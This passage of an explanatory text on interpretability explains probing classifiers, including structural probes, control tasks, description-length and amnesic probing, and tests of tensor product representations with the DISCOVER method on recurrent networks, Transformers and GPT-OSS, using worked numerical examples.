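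The evidence for syntax is much stronger. In "John wanted to buy apples and oranges", "John" is the subject of "wanted". Belinkov trained a probe to classify the relation between two such words from their hidden states, joined into one vector. In all 11 language pairs, the probe was more accurate with states from layer 4 than from layer 1. The gain was largest, at 20 to 25%, for relations that often span many words, such as those between clauses. As the two words got further apart, accuracy fell by as much as 25% in low layers but by less than 5% in the highest layer.

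Stacking layers didn't produce this effect without training. Each layer mixes in more context, but in networks with random weights, the probe did worse on higher layers than on the first. The training task also mattered, since the probe reached about 88% on layer 4 of translation models and only about 80% on the same layer of models trained to copy English.

These probes don't show that an encoder analyzes sentences the way a parser does. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compared recurrent translation encoders with a parser that uses an explicit probabilistic grammar. The parser was less accurate overall, but it often did well on sentences where the encoders did badly, so recurrent networks may have trouble learning some kinds of syntax. Belinkov also gave his probe the two related words, which is an easier test than having it find them.

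### Parse trees as distances between vectors

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether the hidden states of a sentence contain its whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link from "was".

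The structural probe looks for a table of weights $B$ that turns the hidden states into new vectors whose squared distances match the distances in the tree. For a sentence of $n$ words, the error of a given $B$ is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\; \|v_i - v_j\|^2 - T_{ij} \;\Big|, \qquad v_i = B h_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the new vector for the $i$-th word, and $T_{ij}$ is the distance in the tree between the $i$-th and $j$-th words. Training minimizes the total error over all sentences, and dividing by $n^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence, so it can't store the trees of individual sentences.

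Take "zebras chase yaks", where both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose the states are (1, 0, 5) for "zebras", (0, 0, 2) for "chase" and (0, 1, 5) for "yaks", and that $B$ keeps the first two numbers and drops the third:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zebras, chase | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chase, yaks | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| zebras, yaks | 2 | 2 | 2 |

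Before the transformation, the two nouns are closest together because they have the same third number, which may encode word class. After the transformation, all the distances are correct, and linking the words by the shortest connections gives the right tree, with "chase" in the middle.

The probe uses squared distances because ordinary distances can't represent some parse trees. For example, a verb with three dependents should be at distance 1 from each of them, and the dependents should be at distance 2 from each other. No arrangement of points has these ordinary distances, but squared distances work if each link points in a direction at right angles to the others. Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distances also did considerably better in practice.

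Distances alone don't show which word depends on which. A second probe therefore finds weights that make the squared length of each transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree. In the example, "chase" has length and depth 0, and both nouns have length and depth 1.

Hewitt and Manning applied the probes to two language models, ELMo and BERT, neither of which is a sequence-to-sequence model. ELMo has two recurrent layers on top of vectors built from each word's letters, and BERT is a Transformer encoder trained to fill in missing words. They found suitable transformations for both models but not for simple baselines such as the word vectors alone. This result is better evidence of syntactic structure than a high score for part of speech, because a probe can't reconstruct a tree by memorizing one label for each word.

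The trees still contained errors that a parser would not make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. In examples from Hewitt's post, subject and verb stayed close together even with several plural nouns between them. They mostly stayed close even when the verb had the wrong ending, so BERT was probably not just matching a noun and a verb that were both singular.

### The state of things described in a text

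Probes can also test whether a model tracks facts in a text, such as the captain's drowning in the earlier story example. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes to read such facts from pretrained encoder-decoder models. Some of their texts came from a text-based game, and others described changes to the contents of beakers.

Suppose a text says that a beaker contains three units of green liquid and that someone then pours out two. The probe has to predict from the hidden states that one unit is left. Li, Nye and Andreas compared the probe with two baselines, one that always predicts the object's initial state (three units here) and one that always predicts the object's most frequent final state. They scored the predictions for both single objects and whole situations. If the probe gets every fact right for three objects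 out of four, it scores 75% on objects but 0 on the situation.

The researchers concluded that the models represent how objects change and what state they end up in. To check that this information came from the models and not just from the text, they also ran the probe on altered versions of the models. Information about an object was only slightly more available in the words that mention it than in the words for other objects, so someone who looks only at "captain" to find out whether the captain is alive could miss some of that information.

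*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what language models predict instead of what a probe can read, and reached a less favorable result. It concluded that the models either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. Giving models the correct state during training improved both their tracking and the text they generated. A successful probe for the captain's death would therefore be weak evidence that the rest of the story will be consistent with it.

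### Probes that memorize words

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own. Since a sentence's words largely determine their parts of speech, a powerful enough classifier could predict the parts of speech from any state that preserves the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorizing.

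A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. With invented labels, it might look like this:

| Word in context | Correct tag | Control tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| we **walk** home | verb | adverb |
| a long **walk** | noun | adverb |
| a long **road** | noun | verb |

A probe can predict the control tag only by identifying the word and remembering its label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method and explains that it addresses the risk of a probe learning that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence.

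Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They measured it for English part-of-speech tags, using the first recurrent layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

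The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Reducing the MLP to ten neurons barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

The large MLP also often mislabeled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, while the linear probe more often recognized them as parts of singular names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two clues, the final "-s" and the fact that the word is a name, into a category that ELMo may not represent.

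Linear probes are not always the better choice. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a simple probe scored 89.0% and an MLP 92.3%, but the MLP scored slightly higher on the control task than on the real one. When the researchers constrained the MLP, it scored 90.5% with a selectivity of 6.2, close to the simple probe's 6.6. Some syntactic information may therefore be present in a form that the simple probe can't extract.

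Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer may seem better only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Memorization could also affect Belinkov's studies of translation models, which used MLPs with hundreds of neurons as classifiers. It is the biggest concern for their finding that word structure is easier to predict from lower layers, because words themselves may also be easier to identify from those layers. Memorization is a poor explanation for the results on syntactic relations, where accuracy rose in higher layers and the increase was largest for words that were far apart.

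Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels through prompts. The method scored 74.5% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a model's states can't contain the answers to a random task. The objection is sound, because the control label depends only on the word, and a state that preserves the word contains everything needed to look up the label. A high control score shows that a probe can memorize words from these states, but the score depends on the states as well as the probe.

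### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it is to extract a property from the hidden states. They imagine that Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions take few bits.

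Bob also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, Alice avoids sending it by letting both sides train identical probes as the labels arrive. She sends the first few labels without a probe, both train on them, and she uses the result to compress the next block. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, the blocks end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

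Suppose there are 100 labels of four kinds, and each of the first ten takes 2 bits to encode. If the probe then learns the property at once and each of the other 90 labels takes only half a bit, the total is 65 bits. If, for a second property, each of the next 40 labels takes 1.5 bits and each of the last 50 takes half a bit, the total is 105 bits. Both probes end up predicting equally well, but the second property took more data to learn.

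Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large MLP. In each cell, the real task comes first and the control task second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, in kilobits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags need more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags, which would make the selectivity negative, but the real tags still have shorter codes, which means they are easier to learn. Voita and Titov also tried a version that directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and it gave similar results. Code length changed little across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a suitably weak probe.

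The best layer for part of speech still depends on the measure. The real tags take the fewest bits at layer 1, but the gap between real and random tags is widest at layer 2, which also has the highest selectivity. Layer 1 is therefore the better choice for extracting the tags, but layer 2 provides better evidence about what ELMo computes beyond the identity of the word.

### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

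Neither selectivity nor code length shows whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words.

They started with a linear probe, whose weights define directions in the space of hidden states. Removing a direction $w$ of length 1 changes a state $h$ to

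$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

If $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (2, 1), then $w \cdot h$ is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6). After the removal, the probe's score is zero for this state and every other. A new probe may find the same property in another direction, so the procedure repeats the training and removal until a linear probe can do barely better than always guessing the most common label.

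Taking away so many directions could harm a model whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. They applied both procedures to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of the words correctly beforehand:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
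| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's predictions clearly depend on part of speech but apparently not on phrase boundaries at this layer, although a probe can identify those boundaries well above chance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in an earlier layer. The result for syntactic relations is hard to interpret, because each of BERT's hidden states has only 768 numbers and removing any 738 directions leaves very little of it.

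Probe accuracy and importance were almost uncorrelated across the six properties. Six cases are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, and raw accuracy is a crude measure here because always guessing "not a name" is right 86% of the time. Still, the phrase boundaries show that a property can be easy to read from the hidden states and have little effect.

Removing part-of-speech information might also have removed other properties that tend to occur with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct tags back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. With the 45 tags, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7%. This suggests that most of the damage came from losing the tags, though retraining alone would have helped somewhat. With syntactic relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had probably also removed unrelated information.

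In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it guesses a word from context. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model might still use a property stored in a more complicated form.

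### Probes on current language models

Researchers still use these methods and controls on large language models. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe. But researchers now also look for properties beyond grammar, and other shortcuts have become important.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two language models with public weights. The experiment takes hidden states from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and inserts them into another run. A probe predicts which of these states will enable the model to solve the task. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurs.

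To check whether a probe predicts success from position alone, the experiment uses a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which positions tend to succeed. A control task that gives each word a random label would not reveal this shortcut. AUROC measures the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 main probes had higher AUROCs than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must have used something in the states besides position.

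A part-of-speech probe with high selectivity has done more than memorize words, but it could still get some of its accuracy from a word's position in the sentence. A researcher would need a separate control to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong if the control covers only one shortcut.

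## Testing whether a vector encodes a structure of symbols

A probe reads one property from a hidden state and leaves the rest of the state unexplained. A more demanding test is to rebuild the whole vector from a formula that contains only the input words and their positions. If the network's own decoder works just as well with the rebuilt vectors, the formula probably describes well how the network stores its input.

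### The binding problem

Many ways of interpreting hidden states, including linear probes, assume the linear representation hypothesis. In one version, each concept has its own vector, and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give the example "dogs jump" in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the vector for the sentence is (2.6, 1.5).

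A sum of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. A translation model that stored sentences this way would not record who chases whom, and an arithmetic model would represent 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 identically. The binding problem is how a network links each element to its position. Cognitive scientists first studied it as a question about the brain.

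One solution is to have a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". For 80 nouns that can be subjects or objects, a network would have to learn 160 vectors separately. It could instead build each one from a vector for the noun and a vector for the position, which takes only 82 vectors, 80 for the nouns and 2 for the positions.

### Tensor product representations

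The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way to do this in 1990, called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words or letters, each paired with a role, such as "subject" or "first position". Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role has a vector $r$. To form their tensor product, $f \otimes r$, multiply each number in $f$ by each number in $r$ and write the results in a table with one row for each number in $f$. The vector for the whole structure is

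$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are weights that turn the summed table into a vector of the right size.

Take the letters Q = (1, 0) and M = (0, 1), and the roles first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). Leaving out $W$ and $b$, the two possible orders give

$$\text{QM}: \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{MQ}: \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

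The tables differ, so they preserve the order of the letters. Multiplying a table by (1, −1) recovers the first letter. For QM, the top row gives 1 − 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1 − 1 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for Q. For MQ, the same multiplication gives (0, 1), the vector for M.

This works because (1, −1) gives 1 when multiplied with the vector for "first" and 0 when multiplied with the vector for "second". The vector (0, 1) does the reverse and recovers the second letter. Such vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles had the vector (1, 1), the tables for QM and MQ would be identical, because each would contain only the sum of the letters.

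### How DISCOVER works

Nobody designs ordinary networks to use tensor products. McCoy and colleagues test whether the networks learn an equivalent code anyway, with a method they call DISCOVER. Suppose that a GRU encoder and decoder have learned to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every letter in a list.
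2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the formula's output for each training list is as close as possible to the encoder's final vector.
3. Replace the encoder with the formula and pass its vectors to the original decoder, without training the decoder any further.
4. Count how often the decoder's entire output is correct on new lists.

The last two steps are needed because the distance between two vectors is hard to interpret. A small error in one direction might ruin the output, while a large error in another might have no effect.

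For the list Q M Z C, the main role schemes assign these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from the end | 3rd from the end | 2nd from the end | 1st from the end |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
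| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

McCoy and colleagues trained ten GRU models to reverse lists, and all ten got every test list right. When the formula with bidirectional roles replaced the encoder, the decoder's output was correct for at least 99.98% of the lists for each model. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, which makes sense for a task that starts with the last letter. Left-to-right roles did poorly.

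A good fit is informative because the formula is so restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors for any four lists like these must satisfy

$$E(\text{QMZ}) - E(\text{QS}) + E(\text{VS}) = E(\text{VMZ})$$

since everything except V, M and Z cancels out. Nothing in the equations of a GRU forces its states to behave like this, so a network could easily have learned a code that the formula can't reproduce.

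### How the decoder shapes the encoding

The method is older than its name. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, used it on GRU models that copied lists of up to six digits. They combined sequential encoders and decoders with tree-shaped ones, which group the digits according to a fixed rule. The table gives the share of lists that the decoder still copied correctly with the formula in place of the encoder, averaged over five networks:

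| Encoder | Decoder | Left-to-right roles | Bidirectional roles | Tree-position roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | Sequential | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Tree | Sequential | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Sequential | Tree | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Tree | Tree | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The decoder largely determined which roles fit. A sequential encoder trained with a tree decoder produced vectors organized by tree position. When a tree encoder was trained with a sequential decoder, its vectors were organized mainly by list position. The encoder had a smaller effect, visible in the rise from 0.25 to 0.53 in the last column. The decoder probably matters more because the encoder receives its training signal only through the decoder, so it learns to store whatever the decoder can use.

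The weights $W$ were essential. For a network that reversed digits, the formula got at most 0.1% of the lists right without them and up to 99% with them. The networks' vectors therefore match a tensor product only after rotating, stretching or otherwise mixing the coordinates, so a person couldn't read one off directly.

The task also affected the encoding. For networks that sorted digits into ascending order, the bag of words did almost as well as bidirectional roles (0.89 against 0.92). Sorting doesn't require the digits' original positions, and the networks seem to have discarded most of that information.

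McCoy and colleagues found something similar in four existing models that turn sentences into vectors. They tested one of them, InferSent, with a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they replaced InferSent's vectors with approximations, the classifier gave the same answer as with the originals 77% of the time using left-to-right roles and 71% using a bag of words. On film reviews, the two schemes differed by only one point. No scheme worked well for another model, Skip-thought. The researchers suggest that such models learn little about structure because their training tasks hardly require it. But they point out that the models might use roles that nobody tried, or a code that isn't a tensor product.

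### Learning the roles

A failed approximation is hard to interpret if people have to guess the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues encountered this problem with SCAN in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). SCAN is an artificial task in which a model turns commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" should produce two left turns and a jump. Their GRU model got 98.47% of the test commands right, but approximations using role schemes they wrote by hand could successfully replace its encoder on at most 44.00% of commands.

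They therefore had an LSTM choose the roles. It read each command and gave every word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, which it learned along with the rest of the formula. Training also pushed it to choose a single role for each word. With these roles, the decoder's output was correct for 94.83% of commands. When the researchers kept only the strongest role for each word and fitted the formula again, accuracy was 92.44%. They also studied the assignments and wrote a procedure that predicts each word's role.

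This result is harder to evaluate than the one for reversed lists, because the LSTM that assigns the roles is itself a recurrent network and may perform some of the computation that the formula is supposed to explain. The 92.44% result reduces this concern because the formula then used a fixed set of discrete roles, although the LSTM had still chosen them. The handwritten procedure for predicting the roles is better evidence that they follow rules a person can state.

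### The same code in four kinds of network

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues asked whether the result was specific to GRUs. They trained four kinds of network: GRUs, Transformers, a modified Transformer, and multilayer perceptrons, which process a whole list at once. The tasks were to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave it by alternating letters from the two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z.

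The modification was necessary because an ordinary Transformer encoder keeps one vector for every letter, and each vector may only have to store its own letter. In the modified version, the decoder can use only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to contain the whole list.

Bidirectional roles worked for all 12 combinations of network and task. The lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for the modified Transformer on reversal, and all the others were above 0.99. The neighbour scheme did worse in every case even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has 21, so having more roles was not enough for a good fit.

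### What language models store at a period

Large language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues examined the vector for the period at the end. Because these models process text from left to right, the period is the first place where information about the complete sentence is available. The researchers studied seven models with public weights, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b.

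The researchers first checked that a period's vector encodes the text before it. They trained a separate six-layer Transformer to reproduce that text from the vector. It reproduced all sentences like "The spy helped the poet," typically more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and usually more than half of a set of complex sentences. An output counted as correct only if every word matched.

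The researchers then gave this Transformer the formula's vectors in place of the real ones. On the simple sentences, it still scored perfectly when the formula used the roles subject, verb and object. On lists, it did about as well with the formula's vectors as with the real ones when the formula used bidirectional roles.

The complex sentences had varied structures, so linear and syntactic positions no longer coincided. One version of the formula defined a word's role as its linear position from both ends, and another defined it as the word's place in the parse tree, such as "adjective modifying the subject". Linear position fitted much better, which is surprising given how much syntax other researchers have found in language models with methods such as the structural probe.

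Linear roles may have done best because the Transformer had learned to write the words in order, which might favor information about order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new Transformers to write out a parse of the sentence instead. Linear roles still did best. The period's vector thus seems to be closer to an ordered list of words than to a parse tree, and the Transformer may have computed the parses from that list. This result applies only to periods, and the vectors for other words may be organized more by syntax. The comparison also depends on which syntactic roles the researchers defined.

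More surprisingly, the formula's vectors worked better than the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the Transformer reproduced 71% of the complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues argue that the language model's encoding is a noisy version of a tensor product and that the formula removes the noise.

This is plausible, since the Transformer had trained only on real vectors and must have learned to use something in them that the formula reproduces. But the formula is given the complete sentence. Even if the real vector represents a sentence's eighth word too weakly to decode, the formula still includes that word. The 96% therefore shows that the code is regular, but not that the language model reliably stores that much of the sentence.

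### Six symbolic tasks in GPT-OSS

The experiments on periods had another weakness. A separate Transformer read the vectors, and GPT-OSS itself might never use the information. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors while it performed six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making English sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions. The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks.

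The researchers left the instructions and worked examples unchanged because they were the same in every prompt. They replaced every vector after that, in all 25 layers, up to the point where the model begins its answer. This took more than 3,000 hours of GPU computing.

Researchers compared schemes in which a vector stores only its own token with schemes in which it also stores all earlier tokens. The best scheme stored the earlier tokens too and used roles specific to each task. For "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the formula adds up three filler-role pairs, whose fillers are "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the filler's grammatical position with that of "helped", so "spy" has the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb".

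With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors on all six tasks. The largest gap, in arithmetic, was 2.36%. The test covers how the model stores its input but not how it computes the answer. The formula adds one term for each earlier token, and such a sum can't directly hold the product of two of the numbers. GPT-OSS evidently doesn't need its input vectors to contain that product, and probably calculates it while generating the answer.

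The evidence for the task-specific roles themselves is weaker. On the three language tasks, linear positions did nearly as well with fewer roles (993 against 1,130 for passives). But for syllogisms, the task-specific scheme did better than linear positions and used fewer roles.

### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of fillers in roles, a researcher should be able to change one part without disturbing the others. In the example with two letters, changing QM to QQ means subtracting the table for M in second position and adding the one for Q in second position:

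$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the result by (1, −1) or by (0, 1) gives (1, 0), so both letters are now Q. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of intervention for their SCAN model. The researcher uses the fitted formula to change the network's real vector, then checks whether the output changes accordingly.

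Such edits worked almost perfectly on the small networks that store a whole list in one vector. They take more work in GPT-OSS, where information about a word is spread over many vectors. To replace "spy" with "astronaut", McCoy and colleagues had to edit the vectors for "spy" and every later token, in every layer. They tried 31 types of edit with 100 examples each, and on average 90.3% had the intended effect. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

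An edit can also keep a word and change its role. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a researcher can subtract "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add it as an adjective of the object. The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the clause had to change from singular to plural.

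When the researchers edited only the vectors of the words involved, they could still replace one word with another almost as successfully, but moving a word to a new role became much less reliable. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors, and its place in the structure across the vectors of many tokens.

Since linear positions had fitted almost as well as syntactic ones on the language tasks, the edits might have worked by changing only a word's place in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

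- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth position to the eighth. In the first sentence, "popular" starts in a phrase attached to the subject and ends up modifying the object. In the second, it starts on the object and ends up in a phrase attached to the object. If the edits changed only linear position, the edit designed for one sentence would also work on the other. For pairs like this in the tense task, each edit always worked on the sentence it was designed for and never on the other.

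The difference between the two edits was less clear for relative clauses. When the adjective moved toward the start of the sentence, the wrong edit still worked 39% of the time in one direction of the swap and 61% in the other, while the right edit worked at least 98% of the time. The model's vectors probably contain both kinds of position, and syntactic position clearly affects the output.

### Words in roles that the formula has not seen

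None of the results so far rules out the wasteful solution to the binding problem, in which every combination of word and position has its own unrelated vector. The formula can imitate such a code if the filler and role vectors are long enough. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial encoder that assigned a random vector to each pair of letter and position. DISCOVER approximated this encoder well, even though the encoder had no systematic binding.

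To tell the two codes apart, they withheld some letter-position pairs while fitting the formula. The fitting data might leave out C in third position, for example, but include C elsewhere and other letters in third position. The formula can predict the missing combination if the network builds its vectors from separate parts for letter and position, but has no basis for a prediction if every pair has its own vector. With the artificial encoder of random pairs, the formula failed completely on the withheld combinations.

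The comparison needs a strict baseline, because the decoder might place the familiar letters correctly and the others at random. Three unfamiliar letters can fill three empty places in 3! = 6 ways, so a random arrangement is right one time in six. For $n$ withheld pairs, the chance is $1/n!$.

For nearly all the networks, accuracy stayed well above this baseline as the number of withheld pairs grew. The exceptions were the ordinary Transformer trained to interleave letters, GPT-OSS on arithmetic, and the first layers of some models in the experiments on periods. This accuracy is the best evidence that the networks use roles and fillers as separate parts, since it rules out a solution that would have passed every earlier test.

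The result often depended on adding a penalty that encourages short filler and role vectors. In one test on Gemma-3's periods with five withheld pairs, the formula's accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% with it. The penalty can't create regularities that the network lacks, but the difference suggests that the formula sometimes memorizes pairs without it. A high score on familiar pairs alone is therefore weak evidence of binding.

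The researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula. The networks had trained on all of them, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a position where it has never seen that word. Other experiments have found that networks are often bad at this. For instance, after seeing "hedgehog" only as a subject, they make mistakes when it is an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly vectors only for combinations in the training data.

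### How much a close approximation proves

The main weakness of DISCOVER is that the experimenter chooses the roles, and a richer scheme can reproduce a simpler one. If a network uses only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly, because the formula can give the roles (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2) the same vector. The 99.98% accuracy for reversed lists is therefore compatible with a network that mostly uses right-to-left positions. To identify the roles a network uses, a researcher would have to simplify the scheme until the accuracy drops. McCoy and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to show only that some tensor product fits.

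The same problem affects the experiments on GPT-OSS, where each token's vector at every layer supposedly stores all earlier tokens, though some layers may store much less. The inputs also followed a limited set of templates, so people could specify sensible roles in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of roles for an ordinary paragraph of a novel.

DISCOVER also doesn't show how a network computes its vectors. GRUs and Transformers usually have no operation that forms a tensor product, so they must produce an equivalent result another way. Several other proposals for combining fillers and roles are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit can't distinguish between them.

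Cognitive scientists have long debated whether successful neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought, or whether a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer a third view, that networks approximate symbol systems without matching them exactly, and cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits. This rate is evidence against the idea that GPT-OSS has no internal symbolic structure. It is less convincing as evidence that the structure is only approximate, since some edits may have failed because the roles the researchers used were slightly wrong.

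A close fit also doesn't show whether each position has its own direction in the vector space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that small GRUs trained to repeat a sequence distinguish positions by magnitude. The paper compares this arrangement to an onion, because the tokens lie in layers of different sizes and any direction cuts through several layers. It found only this solution in networks with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers. Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 numbers stored each position in a separate linear subspace, but their codes were also compatible with the onion mechanism.

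A single number can illustrate such a code. Let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and divide the letter in second position by ten, so that BC is 2.3 and CB is 3.2. Rounding down gives the first letter, and subtracting it and multiplying by ten gives the second. But rounding is not linear, and no linear probe can read the second letter from this number, because it would have to give C for 1.3 and 2.3 but A for 2.1, which lies between them.

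This code is nevertheless a tensor product representation, with the roles 1 and 0.1. The roles are not linearly independent, so the simple method for recovering a letter fails, but the formula still describes every vector exactly. Editing also works, since changing BC to BA gives 2.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.1, the code for BA. If the onion codes in real GRUs have this form, DISCOVER would fit them and its edits would succeed.

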